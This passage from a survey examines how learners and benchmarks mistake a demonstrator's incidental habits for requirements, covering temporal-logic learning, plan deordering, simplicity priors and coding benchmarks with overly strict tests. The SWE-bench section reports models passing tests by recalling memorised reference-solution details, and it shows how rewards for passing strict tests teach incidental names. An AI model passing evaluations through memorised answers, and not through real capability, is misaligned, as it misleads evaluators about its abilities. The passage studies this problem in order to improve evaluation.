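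The published settings do not support the idea that a preference for longer chains also explains the fork rule. The forest procedure generates the true formula ten times as often as the same formula with the fork rule added. For the procedure that generates sets of chains, the ratio is only 2.6, so the forest prior favours the true formula more strongly here. Both factors are also small compared with a likelihood that can double with every performance. The search is another possible cause. The program moves from one formula to another rather than scoring them all, and it estimates their probabilities from 10,000 samples. Its route depends on the prior, so it could get stuck on different formulas under the two priors.

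A learner can also ask about the orders it is unsure of. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, a robot watches two demonstrations, then performs the task in a way it considers about 50% likely to be acceptable and asks whether it was. In simulation, a learner that received extra demonstrations instead ended up about as confident but less accurate. The paper suggests that identical demonstrations had made it confident in formulas with too many constraints.

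In the user study, 21 people taught a robot to place five pieces, with two demonstrations and three questions each. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of them and wrong by one clause for four. Six other people taught a task where the fork and knife were optional, and the formula was exactly right for only two of them. The robots set the table correctly in every final test, but these tests would not have shown whether a robot had learned an unnecessary order.

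### Counting orders and looking at objects

A system can also look for a reason why one step might depend on another. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) combines the order of steps with a record of which objects each step involves. A step is a moment when someone grasps or releases an object.

The method first asks how strongly the demonstrations lean towards one order. If step $i$ came before step $j$ in $k$ of the $n$ demonstrations that contain both, then

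$$T_{ij} = 1 - I_{1/2}(1+k,\; 1+n-k),$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. The calculation begins by treating every degree of preference as equally plausible and updates on the counts. $T_{ij}$ is then the probability that the demonstrator puts $i$ first more than half the time. Three out of three gives 0.9375, and four out of five gives 0.891. Nine out of ten gives 0.994, so a 90% habit soon looks almost certain. This number measures whether the demonstrator has a tendency, and the tendency may or may not come from the task.

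Checking whether two steps share an object helps to tell a required order from a habitual one. If they do, as when someone picks up a cup and later puts it down, or picks up tongs and then uses them to pick up a sausage, $T_{ij}$ keeps its full value. If the steps share no object, the method multiplies $T_{ij}$ by 0.05. Picking up a battery before a circuit board in all three demonstrations therefore scores only 0.047.

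When a step puts an object down, the method checks whether a later step uses that object as a landmark. If forks always end up in nearly the same position relative to the plate, the plate probably determines where the fork goes, so "plate before fork" keeps more of its value.

The method then turns these scores into a precedence graph. It weighs the evidence for each order against the evidence for its reverse, and two equal scores cancel out. It removes arrows that score below 0.2 and breaks any loops, since a step can't come before itself. Where several arrows in a loop are about equally weak, it cuts them all instead of choosing one arbitrarily. It also removes arrows into a step that are much weaker than the strongest arrow into that step, and it recalculates the scores until the graph stops changing. Finally, it deletes most arrows that a chain of others already implies.

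Röfer and colleagues tested the method on 16 short tasks from an existing collection and eight new ones with up to 14 steps, such as making three coffees and delivering them on a tray. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when the learned graph has exactly the right arrows and falls when arrows are missing or extra.

On the longer tasks, TaPeR beat the counterexample rule when it had only two or three demonstrations. With more, the counterexample rule scored higher and its scores varied less. This fits the chance calculation, because Röfer and colleagues had randomised the order of steps in these recordings, so coincidental orderings soon disappeared.

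To imitate a habit, they then selected demonstrations with similar orders. TaPeR's score fell from 0.95 to 0.92, while the counterexample rule scored 0.82. Adding object information to the order counts improved the F1 score by 11% to 14% on this selection, depending on the number of demonstrations, and by 1% to 4% on the randomised recordings. TaPeR also coped better when the program confused similar steps. With a 30% chance of confusion in the biased selection, its score fell by 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the counterexample rule.

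These results make a good case for using objects when demonstrations are few or repetitive. But the test created its habit by selecting recordings, not by observing people with routines, and its tasks consisted of moving objects, where a shared object is a natural sign that one step depends on another. Elsewhere that sign can mislead in both directions. A fork's position relative to the plate is the same whichever is placed first, as the fourth demonstration in the trial by Pardowitz and colleagues shows. If the demonstrator always starts with the plate, TaPeR may treat that habit as a requirement.

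Conversely, a laboratory technician may have to put the solvent away before picking up a lighter. These steps share no object, so their score can never exceed 0.05, and no number of demonstrations would raise it past the 0.2 threshold for an arrow between them.

### Working from causes

An older approach can recognise an order as habitual even if the demonstrator never varies it, because it relies on knowing why the steps work. Mooney (1988), in *Generalizing the Order of Operators in Macro-Operators*, added it to a program called EGGS. EGGS used *explanation-based learning*, in which a system uses existing knowledge to explain why an example succeeds and keeps only what the explanation needs. Earlier explanation-based programs had not generalised the order of the steps (operators) within a reusable combination (a macro-operator). Mooney's algorithm did so on examples from computer programming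 and story understanding.

The approach describes each step by its preconditions, which must be true before the step can start, and its effects. The order of two steps can matter for two reasons. One step may create a precondition for the other, as when placing the large plate provides a place for the small plate. Or one step may undo a precondition for the other. Polishing a tabletop requires a bare table, so it has to happen before the cloth is laid. Any other order can be ignored. Placing the fork and placing the spoon don't affect each other's preconditions, so one demonstration is enough to drop "fork before spoon".

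Whether steps can be reordered can depend on the objects involved, as Kambhampati and Kedar (1991) showed with toy blocks. If the task is to put block A on B and block C on D, the robot can make the two moves in either order. It would be wrong to generalise this to any two stacking moves. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, the robot has to move B first, because it can't pick up B once A is on top. Their method explains why every order of the original plan works and derives the conditions under which this stays true. Here, the condition is that neither move may cover the block that the other has to pick up.

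### What it costs to remove the unneeded orders

Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, studied how hard it is to simplify the order of a plan's steps when the steps and their causes are known. A *deordering* keeps the steps and only removes ordering constraints, while a *reordering* may also reverse or add them. In both cases, every sequence the new plan permits must still work.

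In the example, a small factory assembles a toy car in nine steps. A worker moves the chassis to one station to mount the wheels and to another to mount the top. Before mounting the wheels, someone has to pressurise an air tank and inflate the tyres. A plan that does everything in sequence, wheels first, takes 29 time units. Removing the unnecessary orderings lets some steps overlap and cuts the time to 25.

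Mounting the top first saves more time, because the slow work on the tyres can happen in the meantime. By the listed durations, the longest unavoidable sequence then takes 18, although the article gives 16. Deordering alone cannot find this plan. The chassis can't be at both stations at once, so one job has to come first, and deordering keeps the original planner's order. It would also keep a demonstrator's habit of mounting the wheels first.

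Removing orderings one at a time until no more can be removed is quick if checking a plan is quick. But the result depends on which ordering is removed first. In one of Bäckström's examples, one choice leaves three orderings and another leaves two. Finding the plan with the fewest orderings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of steps grows. Bäckström also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) still cites this result as the barrier for work on flexible plans.

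Telling a required order from a habitual one is harder when several steps can supply the same thing. Suppose a cook needs oil, salt, flour and eggs, and several deliveries each bring some of them. The cook has to wait for enough deliveries to cover the list, and the plan with the fewest orderings relies on the fewest deliveries. Choosing those deliveries is a hard computational problem called minimum cover. For a household task with about ten steps, a computer can probably try enough combinations, so the difficulty matters more for long industrial plans.

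Shortcuts for finding the required order can retain parts of the demonstrator's order that were only habit. Bäckström examined an algorithm that links each need to the most recent earlier step that could have met it. Given the same three steps in two different sequences, it produced two different graphs, one of which contained orderings that nothing required. A second algorithm, which links each need to the earliest step that could have met it, can also leave unneeded orderings. Bäckström's method of removing orderings one at a time avoids this particular fault because it checks whether the plan still works without each one.

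### When the list of causes is incomplete

All these methods rely on the list of preconditions and effects. If the list leaves out a precondition, the method will drop an order that the task requires, and the learned goal becomes too loose. Suppose someone describes the dinner table to a robot and forgets to say that the bowl stands on the small plate. The robot keeps only "large plate before small plate", which permits 20,160 orders, and in two thirds of them the bowl is put down before the small plate.

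Bäckström calls deordering harmless because every schedule that worked before still works afterwards. That remains true here, since the demonstrated order is still permitted. But the robot may now choose from many other orders, and it checks whether they work using the same faulty list.

An incorrect entry in the description, however, can turn a habit into a requirement. For example, the description might require a fork on the table before a spoon can be placed, perhaps because its author has always done it that way. Demonstrations that place the spoon first would not remove this requirement unless the system also used demonstrations to correct its description.

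The counterexample rule would have kept the bowl after the small plate, because no competent demonstrator puts the bowl down first. A system that has both causes and demonstrations can therefore keep an order that a known precondition explains and drop one that competent people sometimes break. It remains unclear how to treat an order that nobody breaks and no listed cause explains, such as the bowl after the small plate when the precondition is missing from the list, or the fork before the spoon when the demonstrator never varies. More recordings of the same person will not separate these two cases, but someone could try the reverse order where a failure would do little harm, or ask the demonstrator whether it would be acceptable.

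## Correct solutions rejected for differing from the expert's

Software is a good place to count how often a standard based on one expert's work rejects solutions that are just as good, because it is easy to try a task another way and run the program to see whether it still works.

The best-studied case is SWE-bench, a set of tasks from 2023 that tests whether AI models can fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved by submitting a *pull request*, a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review. The pull request contained new code and tests for it. That code is the expert's solution, called the *reference solution*. An AI model sees the report or request and the old code, but not the new tests. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes those tests and breaks none of the existing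 ones.

People wrote these tests, but the error is the same as when a learning algorithm mistakes a habit for a requirement. A programmer who writes tests for one particular change may test details of it that nobody needs, and the tests then reject working solutions that lack those details.

### A function name that the task never mentions

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one flagged task, a user of the scikit-learn library reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. To pass, a solution must issue a warning that the option is being phased out, in the exact words the project's contributors chose in a discussion the AI model can't see. OpenAI discarded every task in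 which any reviewer found a serious flaw, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

The screening missed many strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

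| What the engineers found | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault | 40.6% | 56 |

Only the first row is about correct solutions that differ from the expert's. The second covers cases such as a pull request that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, where the task describes one bug but the tests cover all three. A model that fixes only the described bug has done less than the expert, rather than the same work in a different way.

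The 35.5% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because they gave a good model trouble. The 49 tasks make up about 10% of SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher, since o3 may have passed strict tests among the other 362 tasks by remembering the required details or choosing them by chance.

OpenAI's main example comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which can also draw diagrams of how programs are organised. A user complained that the diagrams did not use type hints, the notes in which programmers record what kind of value a variable holds. The expert who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new test file loads it by name in one of its opening lines, although the name is not in the task description. If a model gives the same helper another name, or puts the code inside an existing function, Python stops at that line with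 an error. The solution then fails without any of the tests in the file having run.

The name is an incidental detail that the learned goal demands, like "fork before spoon" in the dinner table example. The formula for the loss from a learned goal gives zero for anyone who already knows the expert's solution, because that solution always passes. The loss falls on those who have to work out a solution themselves.

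### Passing by knowing the answer

Suppose one model fixes the Pylint problem in 60% of its attempts but uses the name `get_annotation` in only one of every 20 fixes, so it passes 3% of the time. A second model fixes the problem in only 30% of its attempts, but it has seen the expert's solution and always uses the right name, so it passes 30% of the time. The benchmark scores the second model ten times as high as the first, although the second fixes the problem half as often.

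OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI quotes the reasoning for only this task, so memory may not explain all 31. But when OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced details of some reference solutions that could only have come from training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores on it.

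Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of hidden names on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that solvers could neither find in the description nor infer from it. Groups of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap, so a second experiment provides stronger evidence. Ding took the reference solution, which is correct by definition, and withheld one hidden name from it. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

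The hidden names shifted scores in favour of agents that reproduced the originals, but removing the affected tests left the agents' ranking largely unchanged. So strict tests can lower every model's score without changing which model ranks highest. Ding also checked four other benchmarks and found the same problem in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to go with the tests.

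### How much of the trouble is strictness

After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in more depth, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken. Separately, a panel of engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

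That figure combines four faults, only one of which is tests that enforce unstated implementation details. Some task descriptions leave out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others mislead the solver. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading task that asks for one space when the hidden test expects two. The fourth fault is tests that check so little that incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Overly strict tests were the most common of the four faults, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*.

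*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found instead that lax tests were the most common fault. The way the tasks were selected may explain the difference, since OpenAI's filter looked at failed attempts, which are more likely to expose a test that is too strict than one that is too lax. The audit also criticises the list of requirements that the benchmark's makers added to each description to be fair to alternative solutions. The lists give details of the reference solution that the tests depend on, such as function names, but they often also include details that no test checks. A model that follows such a list copies more of the expert's design than even the strict tests require.

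Faros AI, which sells its own system for scoring code, examined 152 solutions that had failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests but that its system had scored above the average for passing ones. It used a language model to sort them by cause of failure. About 23% (35 solutions) worked but differed in design from the official solution. Most of the 152 deserved to fail. Nearly half were close to correct but had a real defect, such as a broken import, and about a fifth were poor solutions that the company's system had overrated.

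There is also evidence that strict tests were rarer in SWE-bench Verified than OpenAI's audit might suggest. The research group Epoch AI has called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low". For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers look at failed solutions to 27 of the benchmark's tasks. The tests had rejected a valid solution in only one, but with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 19% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A direct comparison with the audit would need its verdicts on individual tasks, which OpenAI did not publish, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should disclose the hidden requirements in its tests and give a second score for the tasks without such faults.

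### When the maintainers want it done their way

One could reply that other people will read and change the code, so a project may have good reasons to insist on its own conventions. On this view, a working solution that ignores those conventions is not as good as the expert's.

METR's main experiment supports this. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others failed only on quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards.

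The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. Part of the reason may be that they lacked the usual automated checks. Still, if maintainers reject about a third of the experts' own solutions, their verdicts depend a good deal on personal taste. It is hard to count a requirement as part of the task if maintainers disagree about whether to enforce it.

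*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to write such preferences down. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are informal, and a model has to work out unstated expectations, such as reusing the project's existing code and writing tests that catch real bugs. If the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough solution fixes both. When the benchmark came out in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

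A competent newcomer could learn these expectations by reading the project's code, even though they are as unstated as the name `get_annotation`. The name did not exist until the expert invented it, so nobody could have found it there. Checking whether a newcomer could learn a requirement from the code is a workable way to separate conventions from details of one solution, though it will count a project's pointless habits as conventions along with its useful ones.

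*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the first version of the benchmark separated requirements from preferences. For each criterion, a maintainer decided whether failing it would block the change. A solution that failed any blocking criterion scored zero, while the other criteria only raised or lowered its score. If a maintainer wrongly marked a preference as blocking, a correct solution that didn't follow it would therefore score zero instead of just losing points.

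One of their examples shows how hard the choice can be. The task is to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, which the description names `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is identical, but the solution fails a blocking criterion because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer is therefore objecting to how the code would behave after such a change, not just to how it looks.

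The benchmark also has two safeguards against requiring the expert's own solution. Where many designs could work, a language model adapts the tests to the names and structure of the submitted code. In the Pylint case, it could replace `get_annotation` with whatever the solver had called the function. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) similarly uses an agent to write tests that suit each solution. As a second safeguard, each task's author must write a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the criteria are too rigid. This check covers only the alternatives that the author can think of, and an expert with a fixed way of working may not think of many.

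Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't check this figure, because the tasks are kept private so that models can't train on them. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally accepted in 80% of tasks. Cognition's reviewers often found that the original code didn't handle some unusual case, so a benchmark that used it as the standard could have rejected solutions for handling cases the expert had missed.

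### Matching the master or winning the game

Games let us compare agreement with experts directly with success, because the rules determine who wins. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a neural network on records of professional Go games to predict the expert's next move. It matched the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong amateur (6 dan). Playing its predicted moves without looking ahead was enough to beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games.

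The share of moves that match an expert's is a poor measure of how good a player is, because a move better than the expert's counts as a mistake. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. For comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games. The second network was better at predicting human moves, so scoring the two by agreement with human experts would have ranked it higher, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

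AlphaGo Zero is better known for its win by 100 games to 0, after three days of training, over the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That match is weaker evidence about the value of human examples, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method. AlphaGo Master used much the same method but started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to reach Master's level. Master was not limited to human moves, because it went on to practise with winning as its goal and could keep a winning move that no human would play. If its goal had been to match human moves, practice would have steered it from any stronger move back to the human one, much as the robot that required the left side of the table could not learn to go round the right.

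Language models can also learn from either human solutions or practice that rewards correct results. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a fixed layout, without first training it on worked solutions. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition, the AIME, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The comparison is less clean than the one in Go because the model had already read a vast amount of human text. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, which the reward did not discourage. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek started with some readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, even though that reward slightly lowered performance.

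Rewarding a model for results frees it from the expert's habits only if the check on those results doesn't require the habits too. If the first model in the Pylint example practises with a reward for passing the tests, it fixes the problem in 60 of 100 attempts, but 57 of those fixes get no reward. The three rewarded fixes differ from the others only in the name of a function, so the model learns from them to name the function `get_annotation`.

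## What a preference for simple specifications can remove

A rule that requires correct diagrams and a helper called `get_annotation` is longer than one that requires only correct diagrams. Most habits lengthen a specification like this, so an obvious remedy is a simplicity prior, which favours shorter specifications. Such a prior is good at removing coincidences, but it only delays the learning of a habit that the demonstrator never breaks.

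### Two meanings of "minimal"

Researchers may use "minimal specification" to mean the one with the smallest set of allowed behaviors or the one with the shortest description. For example, a demonstrator might always put down the cup, napkin, plate and bowl in that order when only "plate before bowl" matters.

| Specification | Clauses | Orders it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 | 24 |
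| Plate before bowl | 1 | 12 |
| Plate before bowl, cup before napkin | 2 | 6 |
| Cup before napkin, napkin before plate, plate before bowl | 3 | 1 |

A search for the smallest set leads to the bottom row of this table, which keeps every habit, while a search for the shortest description leads to the top row, the uninformative formula "true". *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning temporal logic, calls learning from acceptable examples alone an ill-posed problem for this reason.

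A preference for short descriptions becomes useful once the learner also has examples of failure. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) proposes a method that tries formulas in order of increasing size, measured by the number of distinct subformulas, until one accepts every good example and rejects every bad one. Suppose a learner setting the table knows that the demonstrator's order is right and that the same order with the plate and bowl swapped is wrong. The only single ordering clause that fits both facts is "plate before bowl", so the learner drops the demonstrator's habits. But demonstrations don't include failures, so something else has to prevent the learner from choosing the formula "true", which accepts everything.

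### A tight fit within a size limit

Roy and colleagues combine the two meanings. The user sets a limit $n$ on the specification's size. Among the specifications within this limit that accept every demonstration, the method returns one whose allowed set does not strictly contain the allowed set of any other.

They apply this to formulas and to automata. An automaton is a machine that reads a trajectory one event at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It accepts the trajectory if it finishes in a state designated as accepting, and its size is its number of states.

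The algorithm for automata starts with a one-state machine that accepts everything. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, to find a better machine. The values describe which state follows which after each event, and which states accept. The new machine must meet four conditions:

1. It is a valid automaton with at most $n$ states.
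2. It accepts every demonstration.
3. It accepts nothing that the current machine rejects.
4. It rejects something that the current machine accepts.

If the solver finds such a machine, that machine becomes the current one and the search repeats. If none exists, the current machine is the answer. Condition 4 can be checked without examining infinitely many trajectories, because Roy and colleagues prove that a difference of this kind between two $n$-state machines always shows up within $n^2$ events.

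In an invented example, a robot has to wipe a table at least once. The demonstrator likes to be thorough and, in three recordings, wipes it two, three and four times. A wipe is the only event, so an automaton can only count wipes.

| States allowed | Smallest set that fits the recordings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any number of wipes, including none |
| 2 | One wipe or more |
| 3 | Two wipes or more |
| 6 | Exactly two, three or four wipes |

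With a limit of two states, the learner finds the true goal. With a limit of three, the solver might tighten "any number" of wipes to "one or more" and then to "two or more", which is as far as it can go. The extra state allows the learned goal to include the habit, so the robot now rejects a table that came clean in one wipe. One stranger answer is a five-state machine that accepts two, three or four wipes, rejects five or six, accepts seven, eight or nine, and so on in fives. With six states, the machine has enough memory to accept the recordings and nothing else.

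The limit here should match the size of the true goal, which the learner doesn't know. If the table really needed two wipes, a limit of two states would produce a goal that is too loose.

The case studies by Roy and colleagues mostly measure speed. On 28 random automata with two to ten states, the algorithm needed on average 14% as many rounds as an earlier method, in about the same time. Roy and colleagues also generated 10,000 acceptable traces from each of 12 common patterns in temporal logic and tried to recover the patterns with two methods that learn formulas. One method returned a formula at least as strict as the true pattern in five cases, and the other in three. The paper doesn't separate exact matches from formulas that were too strict. In the remaining cases, the learned formulas accepted traces that the true pattern forbids. None of these traces came from people with routines,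 so the test doesn't measure how well a size limit keeps habits out.

The last case study in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* used simulated drone flights. According to one learned formula, the drone either glides all the time or never glides. According to another, every change in heading comes with a change in roll. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) report that the search found the gliding formula, which has size four, in 36 seconds. They wanted to explain how the drone's trained policies fly, so a regularity was worth reporting even if nobody required it. As a goal for another drone, the same formula would prevent it from saving power by gliding for half the flight.

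### Making the demonstrations less surprising

Instead of a hard limit on size, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues put a price on it in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*. They give each candidate $\varphi$ an energy,

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi),$$

and treat candidates with lower energy as more probable. Here $\text{size}(\varphi)$ is the length of the candidate's description in a binary code, and $\theta$ is a weight. The surprise $h(\varphi)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that an agent with the goal $\varphi$ would produce the demonstrations. The formula "true" has a very short description, but purposeful behaviour is surprising in an agent with no goal.

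There are infinitely many automata, so the algorithm can't score them all. It searches by making guesses about which trajectories would count as failures:

1. It picks a small automaton that agrees with all the guesses so far. At the start there are none.
2. A planner works out how an agent with that goal would probably behave.
3. The algorithm looks for a point in a demonstration where changing the value of the alternatives would make the demonstrator's choices less surprising. It then picks a likely path that leaves the demonstration there.
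4. It flips the label of that path. If the demonstrator passed up an apparently good path, the path becomes a failure. If the demonstrator took a risk that looks foolish, a bad outcome of that risk may become a success.

The new label goes into the collection and the cycle repeats. The search sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the better collections of labels. In effect, the search generates the negative examples that demonstrations lack.

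Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on the grid with water, drying tiles and a charger. In one experiment, the learner had two complete demonstrations and had to find the whole task. In the other, it had one unfinished demonstration and already knew that the agent should avoid lava and reach the charger. They compared the search with a version that chose the points at random and with a program that listed automata from the smallest up. The guided search found more probable automata in fewer rounds, and needed fewer than six rounds when only the drying rule was missing. It was also faster. It found the whole task in 542 seconds, against 764 for the random version and 617 for the listing program, and the missing rule in 353 seconds, against 464 and 820.

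Both the penalty on size and the preparation of the data simplified the learned specifications. The researchers removed plain white tiles from the labelled paths and merged repeats of the same colour, so an automaton that reads these paths can't count how long the agent stayed on a colour or distinguish two routes over white tiles. These choices would have excluded most habits of pace and route whatever the size penalty. The experiments also used only one or two demonstrations, and a size penalty has the most influence when there is so little data.

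### A fixed price against growing evidence

Suppose each clause costs $c$ bits, which means that adding it halves the prior probability $c$ times. Let $b$ be the chance that an agent that meets the rest of the goal would show the habit anyway. By the likelihood that favours the tightest fit, each demonstration that shows the habit then adds $\log_2(1/b)$ bits in favour of the stricter formula. After $N$ demonstrations without an exception, the stricter formula wins if

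$$N \log_2(1/b) > c.$$

For a habit with a random baseline of 1/2, each demonstration adds one bit of evidence for including the habit in the learned goal. A complexity penalty of 10 bits therefore excludes the habit for the first ten demonstrations but not after the eleventh. The next table gives the first demonstration at which the habit is included for other values.

| Chance of showing the habit anyway | Clause costs 10 bits | 20 bits | 100 bits |
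|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 66 | 132 | 658 |
| 1 in 2 | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

Raising the penalty for each rule doesn't solve the problem, because the same penalty applies to real requirements. The real requirement "plate before bowl" has the same baseline of 1/2 as "cup before napkin", so the learner also adds it at the eleventh demonstration. If the demonstrator always obeys both rules, no penalty lets the learner accept "plate before bowl" and reject "cup before napkin".

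The penalty does help exclude coincidences. If the demonstrator has no preferences, an expected 2.5 of the ten free pairs still look fixed after three demonstrations. Each of these has gained only three bits of evidence, so a 10-bit penalty excludes them all. By the eleventh demonstration, a perfect record would outweigh the penalty, but the expected number of free pairs with such a record has fallen to about 0.01. However, the learner also ignores real requirements for the first ten demonstrations.

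Habits with exceptions take longer to enter the learned specification. If the cup comes first in 90% of the recordings, the 2018 score gains only about 0.37 bits per demonstration, so the habit needs about 27 demonstrations to offset a 10-bit penalty. The penalty only delays such a habit. The forest prior's tenfold preference for the true formula in the dinner-table example was weaker still, at only 3.3 bits.

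### Counting people instead of recordings

The calculation treats each recording as a separate choice. But someone who always puts the cup first probably settled on that order once and has repeated it since, so 20 recordings provide less evidence than 20 separate choices would.

One remedy is to count related recordings as a smaller number of independent ones. Survey statisticians reduce a sample of $N$ related answers to an effective size of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same group. This formula is only a rough approximation for demonstrations, but it changes the outcome. With $\rho = 0.2$, the effective number of recordings from one person never reaches five, so a habit with a baseline of 1/2 can never offset the 10 bits it adds to the specification.

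A more principled remedy is to include habits in the likelihood. Suppose that a person who doesn't care about the order of two steps still has a 20% chance of following a fixed order, which is equally likely to be either one, and otherwise chooses afresh each time. If the order is free, the probability that all $N$ recordings show the cup first is

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N.$$

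If the order is a requirement, the probability is 1. As $N$ grows, the odds in favour of the requirement approach 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits. A 10-bit penalty now excludes the rule, however many times this person sets the table.

The preference for simple specifications also keeps out "plate before bowl", because one person's recordings provide at most 3.3 bits of evidence for that rule. The learner needs four people who always agree, who together provide up to 13.3 bits, since three provide just under 10. These totals assume that the people's habits are independent. If they learned to set a table from the same manual, they may share a pointless habit, and their agreement is then weaker evidence.

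### Habits with short names

The length of a description depends on the language it is in. Suppose a robot's language has a word for "left" but none for "full" or "tilted", and a demonstrator always carries a full cup upright and passes to the left of the table. The rule "pass on the left" might take 10 bits, while the rule about the cup, which the robot has to spell out in sensor readings, might take 60. If each demonstration adds one bit of evidence for each rule, and the robot adopts a rule once the evidence exceeds the rule's length, then from the 11th to the 60th demonstration the robot will always pass on the left but may tilt the cup and spill the drink.

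Examples of failure don't always keep incidental habits out of a learned goal. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the good run, it starts in A and then stays in B. In the bad run, it starts in B and gets stuck in R. The developer wants a rule against getting stuck in R, but a learner may return "start in A, then stay in B". The shortest formula that separates the two runs, by Neider and Gavran's measure, is "start in A", which has size one, while "don't get stuck in R" has size four.

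More data may not help either. In another of their examples, two processes in a program share a resource. From one acceptable run, an existing tool may learn only that the first process begins at its first instruction. This is true of every possible run, so adding more runs won't necessarily change what the tool learns.

Their own tool, ATLAS, lets the user restrict the form and vocabulary of the formula. For the shared resource, the user can ask for a rule that holds at every moment and mentions the critical sections (the parts of the program that use the resource) as often as possible. ATLAS then finds the rule that the two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time. It finds the right rule because the user already knew which features mattered.

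A description in ordinary language can supply some of that knowledge. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, gave a language model a description of the gridworld task and had it judge whether sequences of colours were acceptable. When the model had to answer yes or no, it often guessed, and the learned automata contained features that neither the description nor the labelled examples justified. Letting it answer "unsure" improved the results, since the demonstrations could then fill the gaps. The description itself can also mislead, since it may mention the demonstrator's usual method only because that method is familiar.

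### What people want and how they tend to act

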